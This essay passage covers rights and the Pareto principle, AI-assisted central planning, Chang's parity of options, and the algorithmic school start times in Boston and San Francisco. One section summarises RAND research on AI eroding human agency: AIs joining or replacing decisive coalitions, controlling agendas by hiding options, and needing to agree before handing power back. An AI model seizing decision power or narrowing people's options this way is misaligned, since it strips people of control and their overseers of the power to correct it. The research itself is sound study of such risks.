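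A right of this kind is a side constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains it with a case in which W is about to kill X, Y and Z, and A can prevent this only by killing B. A goal of minimising murders would require A to kill B, but a side constraint forbids it, because it limits what A may do and doesn't require A to keep the total number of murders down. Nozick's reason is that people lead separate lives. I may accept a painful operation now to avoid worse pain later, because I get the benefit. If someone imposes the pain on B for the sake of X, B loses and X gains, and there is no larger person who gains overall.

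This reason doesn't fully support a right to be wrong. It forbids sacrificing Ana for others, but a housing office that moves her from flat B to flat A sacrifices her for nobody, and she gains 3 points. Nozick saw this gap. In one chapter he allows people to cross others' boundaries without consent if they pay full compensation, and on that view the office owes Ana nothing, because she has suffered no net loss. He later returns to a stronger idea of a right, as a claim to decide what happens to the thing in question, and this is the kind of right Ana needs. The encyclopedia describes Nozick's case for it as suggestive but not compelling, and adds that he never explains why rights should outweigh well-being in every case except, perhaps, when the alternative is a moral catastrophe.

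### Rights as permitted moves

Gibbard and Nozick both changed what happens when a right conflicts with a shared preference. Other economists thought that Sen had misdescribed rights. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, distinguish accounts based on outcomes and preferences, like Sen's, from accounts based on actions. For Sen, a person has a right only if her preference between two outcomes constrains which one society chooses. On an action-based account, she has a right if she may do certain things and others may not stop or punish her.

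Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992), in *Individual Rights Revisited*, used a counterexample to argue that Sen's version often clashes with our ordinary idea of a right. In a similar case, Omar and Lena may each visit a food bank on Monday or Tuesday, and neither knows what the other will do. Omar hopes to run into Lena, and Lena hopes to avoid Omar. Omar goes on Tuesday and Lena on Monday. Given Lena's choice, Omar would rather have gone on Monday, and his day is his own business, so Sen's condition rules out this outcome. But nobody interfered with Omar, who simply guessed wrong about which day Lena would go.

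If Omar and Lena are each decisive over all pairs of outcomes that differ only in their own day, every outcome breaks the condition. When the days match, Lena would rather have picked the other day, and when they differ, Omar would. The ranking is circular even without the Pareto principle. Yet letting two people choose when to go to a food bank poses no difficulty in practice.

Gaertner and colleagues therefore describe rights with a *game form*, which lists the actions open to each person and what follows from each combination, without mentioning preferences. Omar's right is his permission to go on either day. A game form allows for mistakes because it contains no score that Omar's choice is supposed to match. It also produces no circle, because it doesn't rank anything.

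The inefficiency can still come back. Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997), in *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes*, worked out which features of a game form bring rights into conflict with the Pareto principle, under different assumptions about how people play. Sen's example shows how much can depend on a detail. Suppose a librarian offers the book to one man and, if he declines, to the other, and that both men know each other's rankings.

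- If the lewd reader gets the first offer, he knows that the prude would decline. He has to choose between b and c, so he takes the book. The result is b, which is inefficient.
- If the prude gets the first offer, he knows that the lewd reader would accept. He has to choose between a and b, so he takes the book. The result is a, which is efficient.

Under both procedures, either man may decline any offer. But a librarian who knew their rankings could decide who reads the book by choosing whom to ask first. Giving people the right to choose does not stop a maximising system from arranging their options to get the result it scores highest.

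A game form also doesn't determine which actions people ought to have. A designer needs some standard for comparing possible sets of rights. *Individual Rights and Social Evaluations* (Pattanaik and Suzumura, 1992) proposes ranking each outcome together with the procedure that led to it, which would distinguish Ana's two routes to flat A. But richer descriptions don't necessarily avoid the theorem's conflict. Mapping Ignorance, a science blog, reports that the philosopher Hun Chung has extended the theorem to people who describe and understand the same events differently, and that the conflict remains.

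### Rights among the goals

Sen concluded that the Pareto principle must sometimes give way, but unlike Nozick, he did not want to put rights beyond all trade-offs. In "Rights and Agency" (1982) he proposed counting the fulfilment and violation of rights among the things that make an outcome good or bad, which is one way of rewriting rules as goals. Such an objective might rank b above a for the two readers, because a would override both men's choices about their own reading.

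Sen supported the proposal with a case in which a woman can save her friend from a violent gang only by breaking into another man's room to find out where the attack will happen. A strict side constraint against breaking in would forbid this. If rights are goals, the damage to one man's privacy is small compared with the attack, so she should break in, and most people would probably agree.

The same arithmetic applies to murder. One killing is a smaller violation than three, so A should kill B to stop W from killing three people. Nozick called views like this a "utilitarianism of rights". Sen answered by letting the value of an outcome depend on who is judging it and what part that person played. A can then treat his own killing of B as worse than W's killings. For software, this means penalizing its own violations more heavily than those it fails to prevent, and the designer has to pick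 the weight. With a weight of two and a half, the software would be permitted to kill one person to save three, but not to save two.

Treating rights as goals suits cases where small violations prevent large ones and the estimates are reliable. It works less well for a housing office, because Ana's wish for flat B will rarely look important beside the office's aims, and the office's own software makes the estimates.

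### Wilt Chamberlain and the weekly update

Nozick also argued that free choice upsets any fixed pattern of distribution. Suppose everyone starts with the income that your favourite principle recommends. A million basketball fans then each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, which makes him $250,000 richer and breaks the pattern. Nozick asks how the new distribution can be unjust if the old one was just and everybody paid willingly. He also asks in what sense the money belonged to the fans if someone may undo what they did with it.

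His target includes any principle that judges a distribution by its figures alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three people, whose incomes could be 12, 10 and 9; 4, 22 and 13; or 20, 8 and 8. The totals are 31, 39 and 36, so a rule that maximises total income picks the second distribution. The figures don't show that, in that distribution, the first person is the second person's slave and the third person is the overseer.

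John Rawls replied that a theory of justice should shape the basic rules of a society and need not continually correct people's holdings. If Chamberlain knows the tax rates before he plays, he never had a claim to the full $250,000, so taking a share of it breaks no promise, and people can plan around taxes they foresee. The encyclopedia suggests Nozick could answer that tastes, skills and opportunities change unpredictably, so a government that keeps aiming at the same pattern must keep changing the rules, and some changes will upset plans people made under the old ones.

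Rawls has the stronger argument about Chamberlain's taxes, because a rule that changes occasionally and with notice interferes far less than one that takes back the money from each ticket. Many patterns are also looser than Nozick supposes. Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* course notes observe that strict equality would rule out Chamberlain's extra income but that most other patterns are more accommodating. Hillel Steiner pointed out, as Mack (2026) reports in *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, that the argument works only against patterns that someone keeps enforcing, not against a single initial distribution.

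Allocation software can easily take away people's control over what it has given them. Suppose a food bank's program assigns crates every Monday, and two households swap rice for tinned fish on Tuesday. If the program treats the crates as theirs, the swap stands. But if it checks what every household has the next Monday and adjusts the new crates to restore its target distribution, it cancels the swap, and people will learn that swapping is pointless.

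### Decisive groups and AI

Sen's notion of being decisive also applies to groups. A coalition is decisive over a pair of outcomes if its members, when they agree on which is better, can determine the choice regardless of what everyone else wants. The weak Pareto principle makes the coalition of everyone decisive over every pair, while minimal liberalism makes two one-person coalitions each decisive over one pair.

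*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, offers a way to track how much control people keep as AI systems enter government and business. It concerns collective agency, the power of people to shape decisions together. The model assumes that one can describe a decision process by listing who takes part, human or AI, and which groups, called decisive coalitions, can settle the result. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how these coalitions are distributed, how small they can be, and who belongs to the minimal ones.

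On a panel of five people that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions, all human. If AI systems replace two members, there are still ten, but only one is all human. If they replace a third, the three AIs can decide everything without the two remaining humans, who need an AI's vote to decide anything. The number and size of the coalitions stay the same throughout, so an observer has to look at who is in them to see the change.

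The model's main formal result is that this erosion ends in a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. Nobody outside the coalition can change what it decides. Minimal liberalism is then impossible, because two people cannot each be decisive over something of their own. The mathematics alone doesn't show that the coalition would include AIs, since it could consist of three human officials. It also doesn't prove that the world is heading toward this end state.

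The claim that people could not recover their agency rests instead on predictions about institutions, which are plausible but could turn out wrong. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux argues that AIs in control would have to agree to hand power back, that people might no longer have the skills to use it, and that removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. He also suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations. That rate is hard to interpret on its own, because it would fall if people stopped thinking and also if the recommendations improved.

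The measures can also miss a loss of individual agency. If five human officers decide by majority where every tenant lives, all ten minimal coalitions consist only of humans, but Ana has no say over her own flat.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways for AI to erode agency. It can replace human decision-makers, join the groups that decide, or control the agenda by shaping which options people see. Boudreaux considers agenda control the most subtle, because people don't know about the options the AI left out. When five officers vote on a shortlist of flats drawn up by software, they have as many decisive coalitions among the listed flats as they would without the software, but no coalition can choose a flat that isn't on the list. RAND is now developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making. To catch agenda control in this example, an auditor would need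 to know which flats were vacant before the software made its list.

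## A planner who knows everything except what people will choose

An auditor with a complete list of vacant flats still wouldn't know which one Ana was going to pick. A planner with unlimited computing power might be able to predict her choice and give her the flat without asking. Economists have argued about such planners for a century in the socialist calculation debate, though they have focused more on materials such as steel and tin than on housing.

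One objection to the planner is that the calculations are too large. Another is that the facts are scattered among millions of people, who often can't put what they know into words. The most radical objection is that some of the facts don't exist until people choose.

### Doing the sums

Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that machines and raw materials have no market prices if nobody can buy or sell them, so a planner can't tell whether a new railway is worth the steel. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, recount how Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself. Lange's board would work by trial and error, raising a price when goods ran short and lowering it when they piled up. It wouldn't need to know beforehand what anyone would buy, because consumers would still choose in the shops and the board would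 react.

Lange later thought a computer could skip the waiting. Martinelli's *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* quotes Lange's prediction that an electronic computer would solve the equations "in less than a second", which made the market look like a pre-electronic computing device. Many economists disagreed. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) describes a long tradition holding that markets reach efficient allocations that no central mechanism could feasibly compute.

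The weakest objection to central planning is now that the calculations are too large. Planners can work out how much each industry must produce, when industries use one another's products, with standard equations introduced by the economist Wassily Leontief. Suppose people want 90 loaves, each loaf takes 0.2 units of electricity, and the power station uses a tenth of what it generates. The bakery needs 18 units, so the station must generate 20 and keep 2. The same method works for a real economy, which has far more industries. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) analyses a program that ran these calculations for 2,600 industries in about eight thousandths of a second.

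Matching people to flats also takes little computation if each tenant's score for each flat is known. There are more than two quintillion ways to put 20 tenants in 20 flats, but a standard algorithm finds the one with the highest total score in a few thousand steps. Problems with many interlocking constraints, such as the school timetables that algorithms drew up for Boston and San Francisco, can be much harder to solve exactly. A planner with unlimited computing power would solve those too, but it would still need the scores.

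### What the man on the spot knows

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that the planners had misidentified the problem. He wrote that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic if one mind had all the facts, but nobody does. Much useful knowledge is about particular times and places. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and someone on a factory floor knows which machine is idle. Statistics lump such things together and lose the differences that matter for a decision. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot".

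This man also needs to know something about the rest of the world, and Hayek thought prices could give him enough information. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises. Users of tin then economise without having to know which happened.

Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. People may have preferences and abilities they have never thought about, or know something relevant but see no reason to report it. In Martinelli's example, a planner who allocates cars would have to know that Sarah's uncle is the local mechanic and would give her a discount because she is the one asking.

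AI weakens this objection too. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI can turn local knowledge into data that a head office can use, for example by learning from transcripts, sensors and the behaviour of skilled workers. A shopkeeper may once have known best which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now find such patterns in its sales data.

Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafés in a chain. If the managers' knowledge cannot be transferred, total output is higher when they own the cafés, because ownership gives them more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, central ownership is certain to produce more if λ is greater than 1 + 3α, where λ is the factor by which central coordination raises the return on a manager's effort and α is the share of that return she could get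 without headquarters. If a manager could get a fifth of the return alone, this condition requires coordination to raise the return by more than 60%.

This is a good argument about cafés, and perhaps about whole industries. Acemoglu (2023) likewise suggests that AI may have changed the situation even if Hayek was right about decentralisation. But the model measures success by total output, so a manager's wish to run her own café counts only to the extent that it makes her work harder. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that economic centralisation can concentrate political power and weaken people's incentives to invest in their skills.

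Others doubt that AI can collect everything that matters. In *AI won't fix central planning*, the Cosmos Institute objects that optimists blur different kinds of knowledge and treat whatever remains unsolved as an engineering detail. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) argues more broadly that markets, bureaucracies and AI models all work with simplified pictures of the world, and that every simplification discards information and tends to favour somebody. In nineteenth-century Chicago, for example, merchants made trade easier by sorting grain into a few broad grades. But this also let the owners of grain elevators mix good grain with bad until the blend just qualified for a higher grade, and farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how.

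A planner could reply by keeping more detail. Hayek granted that it was "just conceptually possible" for one mind with all the information to reach the same solution as the price system. His objection is that the facts are hard to gather, so it is weaker wherever sensors and language models can gather them.

### A simulated planner against two simulated markets

The program that Fernández Salguero analyses compares a planner with markets in artificial economies. Each economy has 150 industries, 140 firms, ten regions and seven groups of people with different needs. The planner sees demand with an error of about 3%, calculates what every industry should produce and gives priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms and prices adjust to each other over ten rounds. A third system, the "meta-market", adds smoother prices and larger reserves.

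A separate part of the program calculates a score, where lower is better, by adding up eleven kinds of loss, including shortages, inequality, poor quality, rights violations and administrative cost. It repeats this with 25 sets of weights because people disagree about which losses matter most.

| | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss in ten training worlds | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
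| Average loss in five further worlds | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Unmet demand for essentials in a fuel crisis | 8% | 78% | 67% |

The planner beat the meta-market under every set of weights in all fifteen worlds, and had the lowest average loss in each of another hundred. The program also searched for combinations of shocks that would reverse the result, but found none. The closest was a supply crunch, where the planner's loss was still about 4% below the meta-market's under the least favourable weights.

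Because the program favours the planner in several ways, Fernández Salguero does not conclude that planning works better. The program scatters the firms at random and doesn't let them move, so in a typical world 61 of the 150 industries have no firm. The planner can supply those industries anyway. The planner also receives an average of the "hidden" local information, which Hayek thought a central authority would struggle to collect. Four of the five further worlds are of types already used in training. The program also fixes the planner's rights violations at zero, so none can show up under any shock.

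He proposes giving all the systems the same production technology, letting firms enter empty industries, and deriving rights violations from what each system does. He also suggests that rights may belong outside the weighted sum, as constraints.

Another omission matters more for agency. The program draws the demand for each good at the start and measures shortages against that figure. Simulated households buy less when a price rises, but if supply falls to match, the program still records a shortage. It cannot record that a household saw the price and chose to do without. Everyone's wants are set as numbers before the economy starts running, and the planner's only difficulty is reading them accurately.

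### Wants that form in the choosing

The economist James Buchanan denied that such numbers exist. In a short 1982 note, *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence*, he objected to the remark, common even among admirers of the market, that its results look like the work of an all-knowing designer. He thought this conceded that such a designer could, in principle, produce the same results without a market.

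Most economists, Buchanan wrote, would say that a designer who knew everyone's utility function and constraints could order the same allocation that the market produces. This view treats the market as merely an efficient way of collecting information. But it assumes that people already have complete utility functions and simply act on them. Buchanan held that nobody in such a world really chooses anything.

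Buchanan argued that real people face genuine choices. Suppose Lena goes to a street market for a table, stops at a stall selling violins, haggles and goes home with a violin. An economist can afterwards fit a function to what she did, and Buchanan accepts such "as if" functions as descriptions. But he says the function came into being as she chose, so nobody could have consulted it that morning. Lena didn't know what she would choose until she was in the market. He concludes that, unless we deny free will, even an all-knowing designer could not have known.

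The last step of Buchanan's argument is the doubtful one. Omar's friend can sometimes tell what Omar will order before Omar has decided, so a person's ignorance of her own future choice doesn't show that nobody else could know it. Buchanan needs the stronger claim that there is no fact to know until she chooses. If Lena's choice is open until she makes it, a planner who knows every fact on Monday morning still doesn't know about the violin. But many philosophers think a choice can be both free and predictable, provided it comes from the person's own reasons. On their view, it is logically possible for the planner to know what Lena will choose.

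Buchanan has another argument, which doesn't rely on free will. He defines the order of a market as the outcome of the process that generates it, so an identical allocation that somebody imposed would not be the same order. Similarly, a pollster who forecasts every vote correctly hasn't elected anybody. The argument is convincing for elections because we already agree that voters should decide them. For flats and violins, the definition can't establish why the process matters, so we need a separate reason, such as the insult of being overridden or the value of authorship.

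Martinelli also holds that full central planning is conceptually impossible, but for a different reason. He distinguishes three kinds of agents: those that merely respond to their surroundings, like a thermostat, those that work out how to reach a given goal, and "proactive" agents that come up with new goals. A market needs proactive entrepreneurs to discover what people might want. Central planning removes them, and Martinelli thinks neither AI nor a public body can replace them.

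That claim about AI may not hold forever. But if an AI did invent new goals, those goals would be its own, and Lena would still have to find out whether she wanted a violin.

### Choices between options on a par

Buchanan says little about why a person's wants would be unfinished before she chooses. The philosopher Ruth Chang (not the Chang who defended Gibbard's contracts) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on whether the future is open. She thinks that in many choices, even all the reasons on each side don't settle which option to take.

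In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) imagines someone tasting a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie to see which she finds tastier. Neither seems better, since one is cool and tart and the other warm and sweet. Adding enough whipped cream definitely makes the pie tastier than it was. If the two had been equally tasty, the improved pie would now be tastier than the sorbet. But she may still find neither tastier, which would mean they were not equal in the first place.

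Chang calls this the small-improvement argument, and it works for flats as well. Suppose A is quiet and has a garden, while B is on a lively square near Ana's friends. Suppose also that Ana has looked at both carefully and makes three judgements:

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A with a new kitchen is better than A without one.
3. A with a new kitchen is still not better than B.

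No function that gives each flat one number can fit all three judgements. Under the first, neither A nor B can have the higher number, so their numbers must be equal. Under the second, A with a new kitchen must have a higher number than A, and therefore than B. But under the third, A with a new kitchen isn't better than B.

Chang calls the relation between A and B parity. Two options are on a par when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. She denies that parity is just ignorance about which option is better. Nobody knows more than the diner about how the desserts taste to her, and a patient choosing between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year may be in the same position.

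She also distinguishes parity from the lack of a common unit. There may be no unit that measures both a slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement is clearly better. An allocation system could therefore do without units if it had a complete ranking, but there is no complete ranking if some options are on a par. The lack of a common unit is still a serious problem for health services that ration treatment by quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year of life by the patient's health. Chang thinks such measures are at best inaccurate if the lack of common units is widespread.

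### Replacing one function with several

A designer might respond by giving the software several functions, such as one that puts more weight on quiet and another on being near friends.

| | Quiet matters more | Friends matter more | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Flat A with new kitchen | 11 | 7 | 9 |
| Flat B | 7 | 9 | 8 |

If the software counts one flat as better only when both functions agree, it reproduces all of Ana's judgements. The new kitchen improves A, and B is neither better nor worse than either version of A. So a set of functions can describe her situation, which a single function could not.

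But the software still has to assign Ana a flat, and the set doesn't identify one flat as the highest-scoring. If the software takes the average, A with the new kitchen beats B by 9 to 8, which contradicts her third judgement. Using each flat's lower score also reduces the set to one number per flat. Otherwise, the software has to pick at random or ask her.

Treating the function as uncertain has a similar result. If the software assigns each function a 50% chance of being Ana's real one, the expected scores are the averages in the table. Uncertainty does give the software a reason to ask Ana, because her answer would be evidence of a preference that already existed. But software that could get the same evidence from her browsing history would have no further reason to consult her.

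Another idea is to give each flat a range of values and treat flats as on a par when their ranges overlap. A might then range from 6 to 10, and A with the new kitchen from 7 to 11. These ranges also overlap, so the software no longer ranks A with the new kitchen above A without it. More elaborate rules could avoid that particular problem, but in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang offers a mathematical proof that parity is incompatible with representing values as intervals.

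Many philosophers who write about hard choices think these choices are cases of vagueness. On this view, "better", like "bald", can be made precise in several acceptable ways, and each function in the set is one of them. Chang replies in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* that we can settle whether the actor Jason Statham is bald by stipulating where baldness begins, which leaves nothing to discuss. But if someone torn between banking and interior design stipulates that banking is better, the question remains as open as before. Critics are unconvinced, and Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that another of Chang's arguments for parity, the "chaining argument", relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with".

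Whether the two flats are on a par or it is vague which is better, Ana's existing preferences don't determine a choice between them. The theories differ on whether the housing office may toss a coin for her. According to Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, uncertainty, vagueness and incomparability all permit a coin toss, but parity never does on the basis of how the options compare. She allows that other considerations, such as saving time, can be a reason to toss a coin, which makes her rule less strict for small choices such as desserts. She wants designers to build machines that recognise hard choices and bring in a human when they meet one.

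Unlike the coin, Ana can commit herself. In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, Kozlovski (2023) explains Chang's view with a choice between working as a musician and working as an accountant. If the careers are on a par, a person can commit to artistic pleasure or financial security, and her commitment gives her a new reason for one career. Kozlovski compares her to an author, and an ordinary decision-maker to a detective looking for the right answer. He accepts that an algorithm could easily produce an answer, but thinks that by relying on it she would lose some of her power to shape who she is.

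On Chang's account, a commitment can create a reason only when the options are already on a par, so Ana couldn't commit her way into preferring the damp basement. Without that limit, she could apparently justify any choice just by deciding that it was right for her. Promises also create new reasons, though we usually make them to somebody else. The idea is plausible for careers and homes, but less so for a choice between two tins of soup.

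Chang also thinks that hard choices rationally permit people to change their minds, even when this leaves them worse off by their own judgement. Suppose Ana gives up A with its new kitchen for B, and later gives up B for A, by which time the kitchen has gone to another flat. She now has a flat she considers worse than the one she started with. Under a single utility function, at least one of these swaps would be a mistake. Chang thinks that allowing people to change direction, even at a loss, is part of the point of hard choices.

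### Decisions that change the person

Some choices also change the standard by which the person will later judge them. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) draws on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's work on big decisions, which change a person and are hard to reverse. A person "opts" when she faces such a decision as her own, aware of the life she is giving up. She can also "drift" into a new life through small steps, without noticing that she is committing herself, or "convert" to one under pressure that overrides her agency. The three differ in how she enters the new life, so she may be happy in a life she drifted into or unhappy in one she opted for.

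Ji argues that AI advice can make drifting look like opting. A student who follows a system's top career suggestion appears to have chosen it, but the ranking may have made one future seem realistic and others hardly worth considering before she had formed a view of her own. In Ji's example, a student picks computer science because AI makes the training look valuable, while AI is also reorganising the junior jobs she hopes to get.

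Better forecasting could improve a system's estimate of her chances of being employed in five years. But Ji argues that the system could not settle what the work will mean to her by then, because doing the work may change what she values. If she would come to love either programming or music after studying it, a forecast of her future satisfaction might support either choice.

Ji proposes that AI systems should say what they can't know about such futures, fit their guidance to people's actual circumstances, and keep alternatives open or help people return to them when a recommended path fails. The last proposal is the most useful for an allocation system, because an office can implement it without a theory of the self. For example, it could let people reapply without losing their place. Ji argues conceptually and doesn't measure how often people mistake drifting for opting. Ji also acknowledges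 that parents and teachers steer young people towards careers too. The concern applies much more to choosing a career or country than to next week's supermarket shifts.

### Whether a forecast can stand in for a choice

Suppose the housing office does have a perfect forecast and knows that Ana will choose flat B. It can clean B and print the lease before she arrives, which takes nothing away from her. It can also cancel her appointment and send her the keys, but then she never gets to make the choice.

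If the office cancels the visit, it has to forecast what Ana *would have* chosen instead of what she will choose, and that may depend on whether the sun was shining on the square, which flat she saw first and whether her sister came along. A perfect forecaster knows what she would choose in every version of the visit. But if she would take B in some versions and A in others, the office has to decide which version counts, and so it decides where she lives. This problem doesn't arise when someone would make the same choice in every version, as Omar might with his usual order in a restaurant.

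If the flats are on a par, a problem remains even when all the versions agree. Suppose Ana would always have chosen B by committing herself to a life near her friends. On Chang's account, that commitment would have given her a reason to prefer B. If the office accurately forecasts her choice and moves her into B before she makes it, the office prevents that commitment, and B is no better for her than A.

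Even if she commits herself to B once she has settled in, as the office might reply, her later contentment wouldn't show that the office picked the right one. People often grow attached to where they live, and she might have grown attached to A as well.

Plenty of people would be glad to skip some choices. Lena may want the food bank to repeat last week's crate, and Ana may tell the housing office to put her wherever it likes. They have then chosen who decides, and a good forecast helps them. But the office can't get that permission by predicting that Ana would give it. Doctors sometimes have to act on what an unconscious patient would have wanted because they can't ask her, but the housing office can call Ana and ask.

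## School timetables set by algorithm in Boston and San Francisco

A housing office can ring Ana because the choice of her flat mostly affects her. A school's start time affects everyone in the school, and other schools too, because they share buses. In December 2017 Boston's school district published new start times that an algorithm had worked out for its 125 schools, and dropped them about two weeks later when parents protested. San Francisco changed the start times of its 133 schools in 2021 with help from two of the researchers who had worked on Boston's, and the new times took effect.

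### What the Boston algorithm minimised

American districts often stagger start times so that one bus can serve several schools each morning. In 1990 Boston chose start times of 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30 and planned to rotate its schools through them every five years, but it never did. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019), written by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) researchers who built the algorithm, reports that the resulting schedule had over 74% of high school students starting before 8:00. Medical research links early starts to lost sleep, lower grades and depression in teenagers. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods also tended to start later than those in poorer ones.

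Such times are hard to change because schools share buses. Suppose one bus serves a high school at 7:30 and an elementary school at 8:30. If the high school moves to 8:30, the district must either move the elementary school to 7:30 or pay for a second bus. Suppose the district assigns a penalty of 5 to an early high school start, 2 to an early elementary school start and 6 to a second bus.

| Timetable | Cost | Cost if each school that moves adds 2 |
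|---|---|---|
| Keep the current times | 5 | 5 |
| Swap the two schools | 2 | 6 |
| Start both at 8:30 with a second bus | 6 | 8 |

The software swaps the schools, unless the district also counts disruption, in which case it leaves them alone.

Boston's objective had the same form. It contained a penalty for each school at each possible time, and a penalty for each pair of schools at each pair of times, based on how easily the two schools could share buses. There were far too many timetables to check one by one, so the algorithm started with one and improved it. It picked a few schools at random, found the best times for them while holding the rest fixed, and repeated these steps until it stopped finding improvements.

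The objective function combined several aims. From 2016 the district consulted families about their broad values and drew four main aims from the answers: more high school students starting after 8:00, fewer elementary pupils finishing after 4:00, suitable times for schools with many special-needs pupils, and savings on buses to spend in classrooms. It also wanted to achieve these fairly across the city. Policymakers set the weights. The MIT team calculated tens of thousands of trade-offs, and the district picked the timetable it preferred.

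None of the four aims was to give parents the start times they wanted. Families and staff tended to favour starts between 8:00 and 8:30, but they disagreed widely, even within a single school. Bertsimas and colleagues calculated that each extra point on a satisfaction score could require dozens more buses. Schools with poorer pupils also returned fewer surveys, so a timetable based on the answers might have favoured better-off families. These are good reasons not to maximise stated preferences, but a parent may agree that teenagers should sleep longer and still object to how early her six-year-old would have to get up as a result.

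According to Sleep Review, the district did consider whether families in different neighbourhoods could choose between schools with different start times. But a family could get a different start time only by changing schools. Boston already let parents choose among schools, and some had presumably picked one for a start time that the plan would now change.

### From a unanimous vote to withdrawal

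On 6 December 2017 the Boston School Committee voted unanimously for a policy that set out the aims of a new timetable, which the district published the next day. The timetable would have changed start times at 105 of the 125 schools. It would have raised the share of secondary students who started at or after 8:00 from 27% to 94%, and cut the share of elementary pupils who finished after 4:00 from 33% to 15%.

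Law professor Ellen Goodman adds in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) that about 54% of pupils in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the existing times, 39% of white pupils started in that slot, and they were the only group for whom it was the most common.

*Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* puts the yearly savings at $12 million, on top of what the district had already saved with better routes. Bertsimas and colleagues put them at up to $18 million, and Education Week (2019) at $20 million. The larger figures may include some of the savings from better routes.

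The district had consulted about 10,000 people, but more than 8,000 signed a petition against the new timetable. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew it. In his letter, printed in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he wrote that the new times would have met the district's academic goals but disrupted family life more than the district had intended. The district kept the new bus routes, which had taken 50 buses off the road.

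Many parents objected to the result. Start times at some elementary schools would have moved from 9:30 to 7:15 a.m. Families with children at different schools would have had to manage up to three bus schedules, and some expected to pay more for after-school care. Others worried that teenagers would finish school too late for their jobs. According to NBC Boston, a teacher told a public meeting that young children would arrive too short of sleep to learn. The plan was meant to prevent the same problem among teenagers. The NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice opposed the plan because poorer households had less flexibility to adjust to it.

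Others objected to how the district made its decision. In the Bay State Banner, the Boston Education Justice Alliance complained that officials had asked parents about later starts for high schools but not about earlier starts for elementary schools. It also said that the people affected had no say in what data the algorithm used, and that announcing the times a day after the vote showed the district had never meant to listen. The Boston Teachers Union, which posted part of that article on its website, called many of the concerns "well-founded" and asked for a thorough consultation. The union acknowledged that the withdrawal would disappoint many families, including those who had welcomed later high school starts.

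These complaints need different remedies. A designer can add a penalty for the disruption of a 7:15 start to the objective, as in the table above. Bertsimas and colleagues propose to do this with the families' "legitimate concerns". Doing so would have helped, since the proposal took no account of parents' working hours or of siblings at different schools, according to MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools*. Goodman thinks that giving stability more weight might have won more support, but with a less equitable result. But no added penalty can answer the complaint that nobody asked the families, because that complaint is about who made the decision.

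The MIT professor Joichi Ito signed a newspaper article against the plan but later had second thoughts. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he recalls seeing a photograph of the protesting parents, who were nearly all white, although white families made up only about 15% of the district. He came to believe that most people would have judged the new times better on the whole if they had understood the aims. He is right that protesters are a poor sample of a city's residents. But a mother may think a timetable is good for Boston and still object that she had no say in how her mornings were rearranged.

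### San Francisco's spreadsheet

In 2019 California passed SB 328, a law that bars high schools from starting before 8:30 and middle schools from starting before 8:00. San Francisco's schools then had as many as 18 different start times. In December 2020 the district's chief of operations approached Arthur Delarue, a member of the Boston team, according to an article from UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school.

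Delarue, Sébastien Martin and a new colleague, Zhen Lian, stopped looking for the best timetable and settled for ones that were "good enough", meaning that they wouldn't wreck the bus budget. A simpler estimate of bus costs let them produce a timetable in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. They linked a few thousand good options to a Google spreadsheet, where officials could tick boxes for their constraints, see the best timetables that met them, and change their choices. By April 2021 the San Francisco district had settled on three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. Many elementary schools near each other now finished at the same time, so their teachers could train together, and the district saved nearly $5.5 million a year on buses.

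This way of working is called interactive optimisation. In an early abstract of *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Lian describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which officials understand the aims but can't solve the scheduling problem, while researchers have the algorithms but don't know enough about the policy. The researchers used a simple mathematical model of two such teams to argue that keeping them from waiting for each other matters more than making either one faster. A district should therefore invest in better interactive tools before faster algorithms.

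The spreadsheet also helped because the officials had not settled their aims. The researchers say the aims were not well defined, let alone ranked, and that officials worked them out partly by seeing what was possible. Lena found out that she wanted a violin in much the same way. Boston's officials had also compared scenarios, but far more slowly.

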